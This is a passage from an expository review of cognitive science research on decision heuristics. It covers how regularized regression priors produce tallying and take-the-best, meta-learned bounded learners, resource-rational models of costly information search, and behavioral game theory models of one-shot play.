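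With a penalty of strength θ, a single cue that is right on R pairs and wrong on W pairs has a weight of (R − W) / (R + W + θ). A cue that is right on 17 of 20 pairs and wrong on the other 3 has a weight of 14/20 = 0.70 without a penalty and 14/40 = 0.35 with θ = 20.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a person believes, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a bell curve centered on zero with variance η². This belief is the *prior*. If the error in y has variance σ², the person's best estimates after seeing the data are the ridge weights with θ = σ²/η². A narrower curve is a stronger prior and gives a larger penalty.

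### How a strong prior becomes tallying

A large ridge penalty doesn't produce tallying by itself. Suppose there are 20 training pairs and three uncorrelated cues. Cue A is right on 17 pairs, and B and C are right on 13 each. With penalty θ, the ridge weights are 14/(20 + θ) for A and 6/(20 + θ) for B and C. All three weights shrink as θ grows, but the ratio of A's weight to each of the others stays at 14 to 6, so the decisions don't change.

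Tallying appears once the person also knows each cue's direction, for example that an extra bedroom never lowers a house's price. Parpart and colleagues call this version the *half-ridge* model, because it cuts off the half of the bell curve with the wrong sign. The derivation goes as follows for uncorrelated cues with σ² = 1:

1. Before the cut, the estimate of a weight after 20 pairs is a bell curve with mean (R − W)/(20 + θ) and standard deviation 1/√(20 + θ).
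2. As θ grows, the mean shrinks like 1/θ but the standard deviation shrinks only like 1/√θ. The mean becomes tiny compared with the spread, and the curve is nearly centered on zero.
3. Cutting off the negative half then leaves half a bell curve, whose average is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations.
4. The standard deviation is the same for every cue, so all the weights become equal, as in tallying.

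The general proof also covers correlated cues. The table shows the average weights in the example and the choices they lead to on two kinds of new pairs.

| Penalty θ | Weight of A | Weight of B and of C | A against B and C | A against B, with C tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.34 | Follow A | Follow A |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Follow B and C | Follow A |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.027 | Follow B and C | Follow A |
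| Infinite | Equal to the others | Equal to the others | Follow B and C | Guess |

With no penalty, A narrowly outweighs B and C together (0.70 against 0.68). With a penalty of 20, A no longer outweighs the pair, but it still has more weight than B alone. With the most extreme penalty, the training data have no influence, and the model's predictions depend only on the known directions.

With known directions, the *lasso*, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, also leads to tallying. One might expect it to lead to take-the-best instead, because it is known for setting many weights to exactly zero.

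### How ignoring overlap becomes take-the-best

To reach take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues penalized the overlap among cues, which the heuristic ignores. Their covariance model runs one copy of the regression for each cue, and each copy penalizes only the weights of the other cues. For a new pair, the model follows the copy whose output is farthest from zero.

With no penalty, all the copies are the same ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, the other cues' weights vanish, and each copy becomes a one-cue regression with the weight 2v − 1. If the model then follows the output farthest from zero, it relies on the most valid cue that favors one of the options, as take-the-best does. If it instead counts how many outputs favor each option, it becomes tallying, with cue directions learned from the data.

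Parpart and colleagues illustrate cue validity with five comparisons that also work as a training set here:

| Comparison | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Tie | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 3 | Tie | Right | Tie | Left |
| 4 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 5 | Left | Left | Right | Left |

The three cues have validities of 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3. Cue 3 is wrong more often than right, so it counts in favor of the option it points away from. Ordinary regression gives the cues weights of 0.40, 0.37 and −0.34, so cue 1 gets slightly more weight than cue 2 even though cue 2 is more valid.

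Now take two new pairs. In both, cue 1 points left and cue 2 points right. Cue 3 is tied in pair P and points right in pair Q. The outputs of the three copies are:

| Penalty | Outputs for P | Choice | Outputs for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | Left | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | Left |
| 1 | 0.09, −0.20, 0.00 | Right | 0.36, 0.00, 0.33 | Left |
| Infinite | 0.50, −0.60, 0.00 | Right | 0.50, −0.60, 0.33 | Right |

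The moderate model matches take-the-best on P and ordinary regression on Q. It relies more on cue 2 than regression does, but cues 1 and 3 together can still outweigh it.

This derivation is less natural than the one for tallying. The prior removes the overlap among cues, but the rest of the derivation depends on an instruction to follow the largest output, which Parpart and colleagues had to add separately.

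### Where the best penalty lay

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the twenty data sets from the 1999 comparison of take-the-best and regression. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, tested them on the remaining pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. Two of the data sets had too few pairs to train on 115. They tried about 20 strengths of the prior, from nearly zero to a million.

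The half-ridge model did best with an intermediate prior in all twenty data sets and at every training size. Regression with known cue directions also beat tallying, reversing the 1999 result. Parpart and colleagues say this is because regression could no longer get a cue's direction wrong. So much of tallying's earlier advantage seems to have come from regression misjudging directions in small samples. The researchers took the directions from the complete data sets, including the test pairs, but this helped tallying too.

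The covariance model has to learn the directions, and here the heuristics regained their advantage. With 10 or 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. An intermediate prior again did better than both extremes. The main text reports this for all 20 data sets, but according to the appendix, performance with the take-the-best rule "usually" peaked in the middle.

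Sample size mattered in the way the bias-variance account predicts. For house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training pairs and worse after 100. But as the training sample grew, the best prior strength stayed roughly the same.

One possible objection is that the same house could appear in both a training pair and a test pair, a flaw much like the one Brighton found in Chater and colleagues' contest. Parpart and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with training sets made from 5, 7 or 16 objects. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points for every model, and fell most for those with weak priors. The heuristics still beat regression in the same data sets as before, and the peak hardly moved.

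### Does ignoring information ever help?

Parpart and colleagues reject Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that ignoring information can improve judgments even when thinking takes no effort. In their view, heuristics predict well because they act as strong priors that roughly suit many real environments. Someone with unlimited computing power would do better by keeping all the information and giving it less weight.

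Parpart and colleagues base part of their argument on a general theorem. If a Bayesian model correctly describes how the data arise, including the distribution of the weights, extra information can't make its predictions worse on average. They acknowledge that the covariance model doesn't meet this strong condition, because it treats copies of one outcome as separate outcomes. Their case for take-the-best therefore depends on the simulations.

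On the other side, Brighton (2020) argues in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* that most uncertainty in the natural world can't be quantified. If so, optimality is no longer a useful goal, and the remaining question is which algorithm predicts best.

This is a good reply to the theorem, since a house buyer doesn't know the true distribution of cue weights, but a weaker reply to the simulations, which test prediction. A stronger objection to the simulations is that a person who uses take-the-best has no penalty to set. Parpart and colleagues found the best penalty from accuracy on the test pairs, while a real learner would have to choose it from a handful of training pairs or from experience with similar problems. Experience could plausibly be enough, since the best value barely depended on the sample size. But a fairer contest would set the regression's penalty before the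 test.

A rule can also be optimal by a standard other than accuracy. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) uses active inference, a theory in which agents minimize a quantity called expected free energy, to derive rules that stop after a few cues. When an agent is unsure how reliable its information is, the best policy under this theory is to go through cues in order of validity and stop early. This policy matches take-the-best when the validities meet a certain condition, and tallying when they are all equal. A numerical check found no mismatches with take-the-best in 26,696 comparisons that met the condition, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence that people minimize free energy.

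A more practical development is to use the heuristic itself as the prior. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) first fits tallying or take-the-best to the training data, then penalizes a regression for moving away from the heuristic's weights:

Σ (y − w₁x₁ − … − wₘxₘ)² + θ · Σⱼ (wⱼ − hⱼ)²

Here h is the heuristic's set of weights, and ridge regression is the special case in which those weights are all zero. A learner who starts with tallying can move toward unequal weights as evidence accumulates, which tallying alone does not allow.

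None of this shows how people actually choose. Parpart and colleagues suggest that heuristics may fit people's choices only because they resemble a more sophisticated strategy with a moderate prior. Alternatively, such a strategy may be too hard to compute, and people may use heuristics to approximate it.

### A learner with limited complexity

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked which rules a learner would arrive at if the learner itself had to be simple. They used *meta-learning*, training a system on many small problems until it could learn new ones quickly. The system was a recurrent neural network, which processes examples one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. In each problem, it made ten choices between two options, each with four numerical attributes, and received the correct answer after each choice. It had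 to estimate from these answers how much each attribute mattered.

The training minimized

prediction error + β · description length

The prediction error is the log-loss used in the comparison of 58 models. The description length is roughly the number of bits needed to store the network's connections. With β = 0, there is no penalty for complexity, and the network approximates full Bayesian learning. A larger β forces it to use fewer connections. This penalizes the storage that the learning method needs, not the time or effort that each decision takes.

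The researchers trained separate networks in three environments. In one, the attributes always came in order of importance, although a high value could be good or bad. In another, high values were always good, but the order of importance was unknown. In the last, there was no such help. To describe the resulting strategies, they borrowed the *Gini coefficient* from research on income inequality:

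G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d · Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here d is the number of attributes, and G uses the absolute values of the weights. G is 0 when the weights are equal. With four attributes, G is highest, at 0.75, when one attribute has all the weight.

With a complexity penalty (β = 0.01), the network trained on ranked attributes put nearly all the weight on the first one, and the network trained with known directions used nearly equal weights. The coefficients of the network trained with neither rankings nor directions covered the whole range, as they would for someone who weighs each attribute separately. Without the penalty, the networks were closer to the heuristics in the first few choices of a problem but later moved to weighted combinations. Binz and colleagues conclude that adapting to the environment produces heuristics only when resources are also limited.

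When the cue directions are known, strong pressure toward simplicity leaves the learner with little more than the signs of the cues, as in the half-ridge derivation. Unlike the covariance model, the network can also produce one-cue choices without a separate decision rule.

### Did people do the same?

Binz and colleagues gave students in Marburg, Germany, the same kind of problem, presented as a sports competition between aliens. Each student made ten choices in each of 30 problems.

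| What students knew | Strategy predicted | Students | Best description of their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | One cue | 28 | One-cue rule for 23 |
| Directions | Equal weights | 24 | Equal weighting for all 24 |
| Neither | Weighted combination | 27 | Limited-complexity learner for 22 |

These results are striking because the attributes were freely available, and earlier studies with such information had mostly found people weighing several cues. The theory's predictions also predate the experiments, which partly answers the complaint that a toolbox of heuristics can explain anything. Students didn't improve from one problem to the next, which is consistent with their having brought their learning method to the experiment.

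The first two comparisons favor the heuristics more than they appear to. The main weighted rival was an ideal learner that ignored the information about order or direction, so students who used that information would match it less closely. A learner with known directions and separate weights would have been a stronger rival. Binz and colleagues also left their own model out of the comparisons for individual students in these two experiments, because its predictions largely overlapped with the heuristics'. When they pooled all the students' choices, their model described both experiments better than the heuristics did. In the ranking experiment, it could also represent students who used more than one attribute. In the direction experiment, its advantage came from the first choice of each problem, when students used the directions before receiving any feedback.

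The last experiment used options with only two attributes, after many students performed at or near chance in a first version with four. In all three experiments, students who were better described by a simpler version of the model tended to answer faster, which is some evidence that β measures something about how they decide.

Gigerenzer and Todd objected in 1999 to theories in which people optimize under limits, because working out when to stop thinking can be harder than solving the original problem. Binz and colleagues reply that in their theory the optimization happens beforehand, through evolution or experience, so a person facing a new choice only has to apply the result. They don't say how much of the optimization comes from each source.

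### Problems written by a language model

Binz and colleagues made up the statistics of their training problems, drawing the weights from a bell curve. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make the problems more realistic by asking a language model, Claude 2, to write them. Claude 2 first proposed attributes and something to predict from them, then filled in the numbers. For decision making, the researchers collected about 7,000 problems for each of the three environments and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on each set. They did not explicitly penalize complexity.

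On Binz's problems, the average Gini coefficient was 0.34 for the learner trained on ranked attributes, 0.07 for the one trained with known directions, and 0.18 for the one trained with neither. The order matches the earlier results. Jagadish and colleagues call the first learner's strategy one-reason decision making, but 0.34 is less than half the maximum of 0.75. Four attributes with weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 would have a coefficient of 0.33, and the last three weights together would equal the first. With realistic problems, the learner moved toward a one-cue rule but did not reach it.

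The researchers then compared models on the choices of Binz's students who knew neither the order nor the directions. They estimated that their learner best described 73% of people when there were two attributes and 63% when there were four. The rivals were a one-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network, and a meta-learner trained on the statistics that the experiment used. The learner's advantage over this last rival suggests that people expect problems to resemble everyday ones more than the experimenter's.

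But the comparison leaves out Binz's limited-complexity learner, which had described most of the students in the two-attribute experiment. It therefore can't show whether realistic priors explain people's choices better than limited resources do, and both could contribute. It also partly assumes that the decision problems are realistic, because Jagadish and colleagues compared them only with one another. They checked the language model's problems against real data sets only in two other areas, learning functions and learning categories.

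## Simple rules derived from the cost of thinking

Binz and colleagues penalized their learner for the storage it needed. A related theory puts the price on thinking itself, counting the time and effort that each decision takes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, say that a person should use whichever procedure h leaves the most after subtracting the cost of carrying it out:

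best procedure = the h that maximizes E[utility of h's result] − E[cost of carrying out h]

The candidates are only the procedures a human brain can carry out. The cost of thinking is what the person's time and mental effort would have been worth if spent on something else. A procedure that picks slightly worse gambles can therefore be the best if it is much quicker.

### When to stop looking

Suppose someone must choose one of three gambles, A, B or C. Drawing a ball from an urn will decide the payoff, and the ball has an 80% chance of being red and a 20% chance of being blue. Each gamble has one payoff for red and one for blue. Every payoff is equally likely to be +100 or −100 points, but all six are hidden, and looking at one costs 10 points. The value of one further look is

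E[highest expected value afterward] − highest expected value now

At the start, every gamble has an expected value of 0. If A's red payoff is +100, A is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it is −100, the person can still take B or C, which are worth 0. Looking at A's red payoff is therefore worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 = 40 points, well above the points deducted for looking. Looking at A's blue payoff would be worth only 10.

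Now suppose that A's red payoff is +100. No single look can improve the choice. Seeing A's blue payoff would leave A worth 100 or 60, still more than B or C, and finding a red payoff of +100 for B would only make B equal to A. Two looks might lead to a better choice, but they cost 20, and no gamble can be worth more than 100. The person should stop and take A, with five of the six payoffs still hidden.

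If A's red payoff is −100, the person should look at B's. If that is also −100, they should take C without looking, because they would have nothing better to switch to if C turned out badly. So the calculation leads to a simple rule of checking only the more likely color and taking the first gamble that is good enough.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Average looks | Left at 10 points a look | Left at 1 point a look |
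|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check red payoffs until one is +100; take the last gamble unseen | 60 | 1.5 | 45 | 58.5 |
| Check all three red payoffs | 60 | 3 | 30 | 57 |
| Look at everything | 67.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 61.5 |

Of these four strategies, the simple rule is best when each look deducts many points, and looking at everything is best when each look deducts few. Making all the payoffs ten times as large would have the same effect as reducing the deduction to 1 point.

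Considering one look at a time can also mislead. If each look deducts 1 point, a person who has found +100 for A's red payoff still gains nothing from any single look. But if they check A's blue payoff and then, if it is −100, B's red one, they average 83.5 points after the deductions, compared with 80 for stopping. Finding an exact solution requires considering whole sequences of looks, and their number grows very quickly with the number of payoffs.

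The same reasoning applies to people who decide by imagining outcomes, as in BEAST. In an analysis described by Lieder and Griffiths, someone who wants to earn as much as possible over many decisions should imagine a single outcome and decide based on it if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome once. Higher stakes justify more imagining.

### Twenty-four hidden payoffs

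In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022), Krueger, Callaway and colleagues used a computer to find the best strategies for a larger version of this problem, then tested whether people use them. They published the final version of the paper in 2024 as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*.

In their experiment, 2,368 people recruited online each made 20 choices among six gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on which of four outcomes occurred. People knew the probability of each outcome but had to click to reveal each payoff. The researchers drew the payoffs from a bell curve centered on zero. The game had 50 versions, which combined two levels of stakes, five patterns of probabilities (from nearly equal to very unequal), and five prices per click (from 0 to 8 points). Each person played one version.

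To find good strategies, their program estimates what each possible click is worth:

w₁ · (value of this click alone) + w₂ · (value of seeing everything about this gamble) + w₃ · (value of seeing everything about all gambles) − w₄ · price

The first three weights add up to 1. The value of a single click is usually an underestimate, because it ignores what the person might do next, and the value of seeing everything is an overestimate. In the example above, after the person finds +100 for A, these two values are 0 and 8.75 points. The program makes the click with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is above zero. For each version of the game, the researchers tried 500 sets of weights, simulated 10,000 decisions with each, and kept the best set.

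They then sorted the program's click patterns into groups of similar ones and found four strategies:

| Strategy | What the person looks at |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Every gamble's payoff for the likeliest outcome |
| Weighted addition | Nearly everything |
| Satisficing take-the-best | Payoffs for the likeliest outcome, one at a time, until one is high enough |
| Extended satisficing take-the-best | Some or all payoffs for the likeliest outcome, then payoffs for less likely outcomes of the most promising gambles |

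Weighted addition here means calculating each gamble's expected value, so it is only loosely a heuristic. Psychologists already knew of weighted addition and take-the-best, but the two satisficing strategies were new. The first of these is the rule from the three-gamble example.

People's clicks fell into the same four groups as the program's, plus a fifth that the program never produced, in which people guessed without looking at anything. But the extended strategy includes any pattern in which a person looks at payoffs for several outcomes and never looks at more payoffs for a less likely outcome than for a more likely one. Finding that people also use it is therefore weaker evidence than finding that they use take-the-best.

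### Did people switch when they should?

| Change in the game | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Less satisficing take-the-best, more of the extended version | Same |
| One outcome much likelier than the rest | More take-the-best | Same |
| Outcomes about equally likely | Mostly the extended version | Often guessed |
| Free clicks | Usually weighted addition | More often the extended version |
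| Price rising from 1 to 8 points | More satisficing take-the-best, less of the extended version and of take-the-best | Same |

The program correctly predicted the direction of most changes, including for strategies that nobody had described before. But some changes were small. For example, doubling the spread of the payoffs changed the use of each satisficing strategy by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

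The program was much worse at predicting which strategy a person would use on a particular choice. Krueger and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.16 for the four shared strategies. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.16 means about 41% agreement.

People also made 3.8 fewer clicks per choice than the program and earned 57% as many points. Using a different strategy from the program's accounted for 63% of the shortfall. More than a third of the whole shortfall came from guessing when looking would have earned them more. About one person in six guessed on more than half of their choices, and some of these online workers may simply have wanted to finish.

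People were much more predictable once they had stopped clicking. They took the gamble with the highest expected value 90% of the time, if payoffs they hadn't seen are counted as average. Expected value and the heuristic aren't rival explanations at this step, because someone who has seen only the payoffs for the most likely outcome, and takes the gamble with the highest of those payoffs, is both using take-the-best and maximizing expected value given what they know.

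Krueger and colleagues compared people only with the program they had developed. A theory in which people learn from experience which rules work well might also predict that people use take-the-best more often when one outcome is very likely. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people adapt to costs and benefits, but it doesn't show that they do so by anything close to optimization.

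### Predicting how well a strategy will work

The program had a separate set of weights for each version of the game. A person who goes from one kind of problem to another needs some way to choose a strategy for each. In 2017, Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict, from the features of a problem, how much each strategy will earn and how long it will take. They then use the strategy with the best predicted balance:

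predicted payoff − (value of a second × predicted seconds)

Suppose a correct answer earns 20 cents and a person's time is worth 1 cent a second. From experience, the person expects weighted addition to be right 85% of the time and take one second per cue, and take-the-best to be right 75% of the time and take three seconds in total. With four cues, weighted addition is worth 17 − 4 = 13 cents and take-the-best 15 − 3 = 12. With twelve cues, weighted addition is worth 5 cents and take-the-best still 12. The person should switch to take-the-best on the first twelve-cue problem they see.

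In Rieskamp and Otto's model, a strategy's appeal depends only on the payoffs it has earned, so that person would switch only after further feedback. Lieder and Griffiths's experiments supported the idea that people gradually learn to choose strategies more efficiently. This learning can be slow, since most of Bröder and Schiffer's participants kept their old rule even after the payoffs changed.

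Krueger's data also contain weak evidence of advance planning. People waited an average of 2.9 seconds before their first click and 0.8 seconds before later ones, and those who waited longer before the first click clicked less afterwards. They may have been choosing a strategy, although they also needed time to read the probabilities.

### Finding the strategy is harder than making the choice

Krueger's program simulated 5 million decisions for each version of the game to find a good decision strategy. Nobody can do that before choosing a gamble. Deciding how long to look for a strategy would also require weighing the benefit of searching longer against the time and effort it takes, and so would deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. This is the regress objection. Krueger and colleagues agree that fully resource-rational decision making is *intractable*, meaning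 that the computation it requires grows too fast for any realistic brain or computer.

Lieder and Griffiths give the same reply as Binz and colleagues, that evolution and experience have already found the solution for most decisions.

That reply assumes that evolution and learning could find the solution. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* presents a proof that evolving resource-rational minds is also intractable. The same is true of evolving an adaptive toolbox, so the objection also applies to Gigerenzer's program. Classical rationality is tractable to evolve, but it leaves each person with intractable calculations.

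Such proofs generally concern the hardest cases of a problem, and evolution may have faced easier ones or found only rough solutions. Lieder and Griffiths expect that people's heuristics won't be perfectly resource-rational, and say that people may need further heuristics to choose among them. Allowing for this imperfection makes the theory more believable but less precise. In a commentary published with their article, the philosopher Matteo Colombo points out that we can't call a departure from the optimum an error until someone specifies how close to it people should be.

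### Could any behavior look optimal?

Another objection is that researchers can choose the costs to fit the behavior after seeing it, since nobody can observe what thinking costs a person. In the three-gamble example, a cost above 40 points a look makes guessing optimal, and a cost of zero justifies looking at everything. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object in a commentary that the limits also change from topic to topic, such as time for decisions and storage for memory. They propose using one limit throughout, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that the theory becomes meaningless if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, and that it can't explain why people drive drunk or die taking selfies.

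The theory does rule out some behavior if every look takes the same effort. No positive amount of effort per look can justify looking only at the blue payoffs, because the red ones take the same effort and the first red one is worth four times as much. Which payoffs a person looks at is therefore a better test of the theory than how many they look at.

Krueger's data allow this kind of test. Matching the average number of clicks people made required adding a hidden cost of 2.1 points per click for effort. This explained only 23% of the shortfall in points, and agreement on strategies fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so adjusting this one cost did not make people look optimal. The objection would be stronger if researchers then added separate costs for each kind of information, which Krueger and colleagues consider more realistic.

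A general cost of thinking also can't explain every departure from the optimum. People gathered too little information about the gambles, but Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much when judging whether more dots are moving left or right. A higher cost would explain the first result but make the second harder to explain.

Lieder and Griffiths see both benefits and risks in adjustable costs. They want researchers to measure mental limits independently, which they admit is still difficult, or otherwise to judge a model by how well it predicts results it wasn't built to explain. One alternative is to study situations where the cost is partly visible. In online chess, every second of thought comes off the player's clock, and a chess engine can estimate how much a move would improve with more thought. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025)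 finds that players' thinking times reflect both the benefit of thinking and the cost of using up time.

Explanations based on plausible but unmeasured costs can easily go wrong. In *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* (2024), Bolenz and Pachur used a resource-rational model to study risky choices and found that older adults' strategies differed from younger adults' but were no simpler. One might have expected simpler strategies, on the assumption that thinking becomes more costly with age.

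### Rivals of optimization, or its results?

Gigerenzer and his colleagues distinguish bounded rationality from *optimization under constraints*, in which a person searches until more information is no longer worth what it takes to get. The economist George Stigler described shoppers this way in 1961, as optimally balancing the time they spend comparing prices against the money they save. Gigerenzer and Todd object that deciding when to stop can be harder than the original problem, and their objection applies to these shoppers.

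Lieder and Griffiths answer that the charge of requiring impossible calculations doesn't apply to their theory, because in it people don't solve the optimization problem themselves. They add that Stigler counted only the resources spent collecting information. Once the effort of thinking is counted too, optimizing under constraints in one's head takes so much of it that a simple rule will nearly always do better overall. This is a good answer to the charge. It makes the optimization a claim about where heuristics come from, which needs different evidence from a claim about what people do when they choose.

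The answer works less well outside the laboratory because the formula assumes known outcomes and probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths relax this assumption by averaging over all the environments that fit a person's limited information, but someone still has to list those environments and weight them. Brighton's argument that most natural uncertainty can't be quantified applies to this step. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers have applied their automatic methods only to simple laboratory tasks with a fully known structure.

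The two sides also give different reasons for ignoring information. In Krueger's game, more information never makes a choice worse, because the probabilities are known and there is nothing to overfit. When clicks are free, the program usually looks at nearly everything. The experiment therefore can't test Gigerenzer's claim that ignoring information can improve judgments. A person judging city sizes from a few known examples may have reason to stop early both to save effort and to avoid overfitting.

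Heuristics can result from optimization and still rival utility models as descriptions of how people choose. A utility model that scores all six gambles on all four outcomes describes someone who looks at 24 payoffs, and few people did that when clicks cost money. But the optimization behind a heuristic is useful for prediction only if it correctly predicts when people will use that heuristic. In Krueger's experiment, it did so fairly well for groups but poorly for single choices. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that, at worst, their approach may produce only "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than standard models do.

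## Equilibrium and simple rules as predictors of one-shot human play

An opponent in a game can anticipate a player's choice, unlike the gambles or phones a person chooses among. In a *matrix game*, two players choose at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Researchers often study first-time play, in which people face each game once, against a stranger, without learning how earlier games turned out. Equilibrium on its own predicts these choices poorly, and simple rules do much better. Equilibrium models that allow for mistakes are closer to simple rules in accuracy.

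### One game by hand

*Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2017) reprints the game below from an earlier experiment. Each cell shows your points, then the other player's.

| Your choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Share of people choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 35, 55 | 100, 30 | 34% |
| B | 55, 35 | 40, 40 | 20, 0 | 65% |
| C | 30, 100 | 0, 20 | 0, 0 | 0% |

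C always gives a player fewer points than B, so neither player should choose it. Once both players rule out C, B gives more than A whichever remaining option the other player picks (55 points rather than 0, or 40 rather than 35). The only equilibrium is for both to pick B and get 40 points each.

Simpler rules need fewer steps:

| Rule | What the player compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: best reply to random play | Own average payoffs of 45, 38 and 10 | A |
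| Maximin: best worst case | Own lowest payoffs of 0, 20 and 0 | B |
| Largest joint payoff | Highest totals of 130, 90 and 130 | A or C |
| Level 2: best reply to level 1 | Own payoffs if the other picks A | B |
| Level 3: best reply to level 2 | Own payoffs if the other picks B | B |

Equilibrium, maximin and level-k reasoning from level 2 up all correctly predict the most common choice, but none accounts for the one-third of people who picked A.

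Level 1 is both a heuristic and a utility model. It ignores all of the opponent's payoffs, which makes it a heuristic, but it also maximizes expected value, treating the opponent's choices as equally likely.

### Which rules do people seem to follow?

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, gave students 18 games and hid the payoffs behind boxes on a screen, much as researchers later did with gambles. They compared each student's choices with nine rules, including equilibrium and all the simpler rules above except level 3. Most students made the equilibrium choice when one or two rounds of ruling out inferior options were enough to solve the game. Far fewer did so when a game needed three rounds or had no inferior options to rule out.

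Choices alone could not distinguish some of the rules. For example, level 2 makes nearly the same choices as *dominance-1*, which drops the opponent's inferior options and treats the rest as equally likely. But the two rules require looking at different payoffs, and the students' searches fit level 2 better. Using both choices and searches, Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated that level 1 and level 2 described 65% to 90% of the students. These shares come from fitting the 18 games, so they don't measure how well the rules would predict choices in new games.

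Level-k could also be just an as-if model. In a 2008 experiment, Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker asked people what they expected their opponent to do, and many didn't choose the best reply to their own answer. Eye-tracking studies have found that people don't look at payoffs in the order one would expect if they first formed a belief and then replied to it.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into *quantal response equilibrium*. Each player picks option i with probability

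p(i) = e^(λ · u(i)) / Σⱼ e^(λ · u(j))

Here u(i) is the option's expected payoff, given the probabilities with which the other player really chooses, mistakes included. This is the logit rule from the gambling studies, with λ in place of θ, so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Solving the formula for both players at once in the game above gives these shares:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
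| 0.02 | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Infinite | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Actual choices | 34% | 65% | 0% |

The model can explain why so many people picked A. An opponent might pick C by mistake, and A yields 100 points against C. With λ = 0.05, A is worth about 31 points, B 43 and C 10, so choosing A instead of B loses only about 12 points. The model is also testable, because no value of λ gives A a share above about 37%.

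One weakness is that λ depends on the size of the payoffs. If an experimenter doubles every payoff, the model predicts fewer mistakes unless λ is halved. People might make fewer mistakes when real stakes are higher, but this dependence makes it hard to apply an estimate of λ from one experiment to another.

### Ten experiments and 142 games

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten published experiments. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the remaining games.

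In 82% of the games, some people made choices that every equilibrium rules out, so ordinary equilibrium would have scored zero. The researchers therefore assumed that people follow an equilibrium some of the time and otherwise choose at random. The best-fitting share of random choices was well over half. Even with this adjustment, equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioral models in eight of the ten experiments.

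Quantal response equilibrium did better than level-k in some experiments and worse in others. This suggests that people make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more, and that they reason only a few steps ahead. *Quantal level-k*, which combines the two ideas, predicted best overall among the published models.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler, two-parameter version that predicted slightly better. It builds on the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which a player responds to a mixture of all lower levels instead of just the level below. One parameter is λ and the other, τ, is the average number of steps people reason. The original cognitive hierarchy model, in which players above level 0 make no mistakes, made the data about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did. The new version made them about 10¹¹⁰ times as probable. These ratios multiply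 across choices, so a model that gives each of 1,000 choices a 20% higher probability than guessing does reaches a ratio of about 10⁷⁹.

The inventors of the cognitive hierarchy had suggested τ = 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a value between 0.70 and 0.76 for their data. In the game above, the original model with τ = 1.5 predicts that 41% will pick A and 52% B. With τ = 0.73, it predicts 51% for A and 33% for B, which gets the favorite wrong. Although the higher value does better in this game, it does worse over the 142. *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses 1.5 for its benchmark predictions in 1,500 new games, because no human data were available for choosing another value.

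Quantal level-k also put about 32% of people at level 0, where it assumes they choose at random. Many of these people may be using simple rules that the model leaves out. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown look for rules that could replace random choice at level 0, such as seeking the largest joint payoff. *ElementaryNet* (2025) cites their later finding that level-0 rules based on heuristics substantially improve predictions. In such a model, heuristics improve predictions of higher-level players as well as level-0 players, because higher-level players respond to level-0 play.

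### Games designed to defeat a rule

Fudenberg and Liang tried to predict only the most common choice in each game. They started with 86 laboratory games, each with three options per player. Level 1 was right in 72% of them and equilibrium in 42%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

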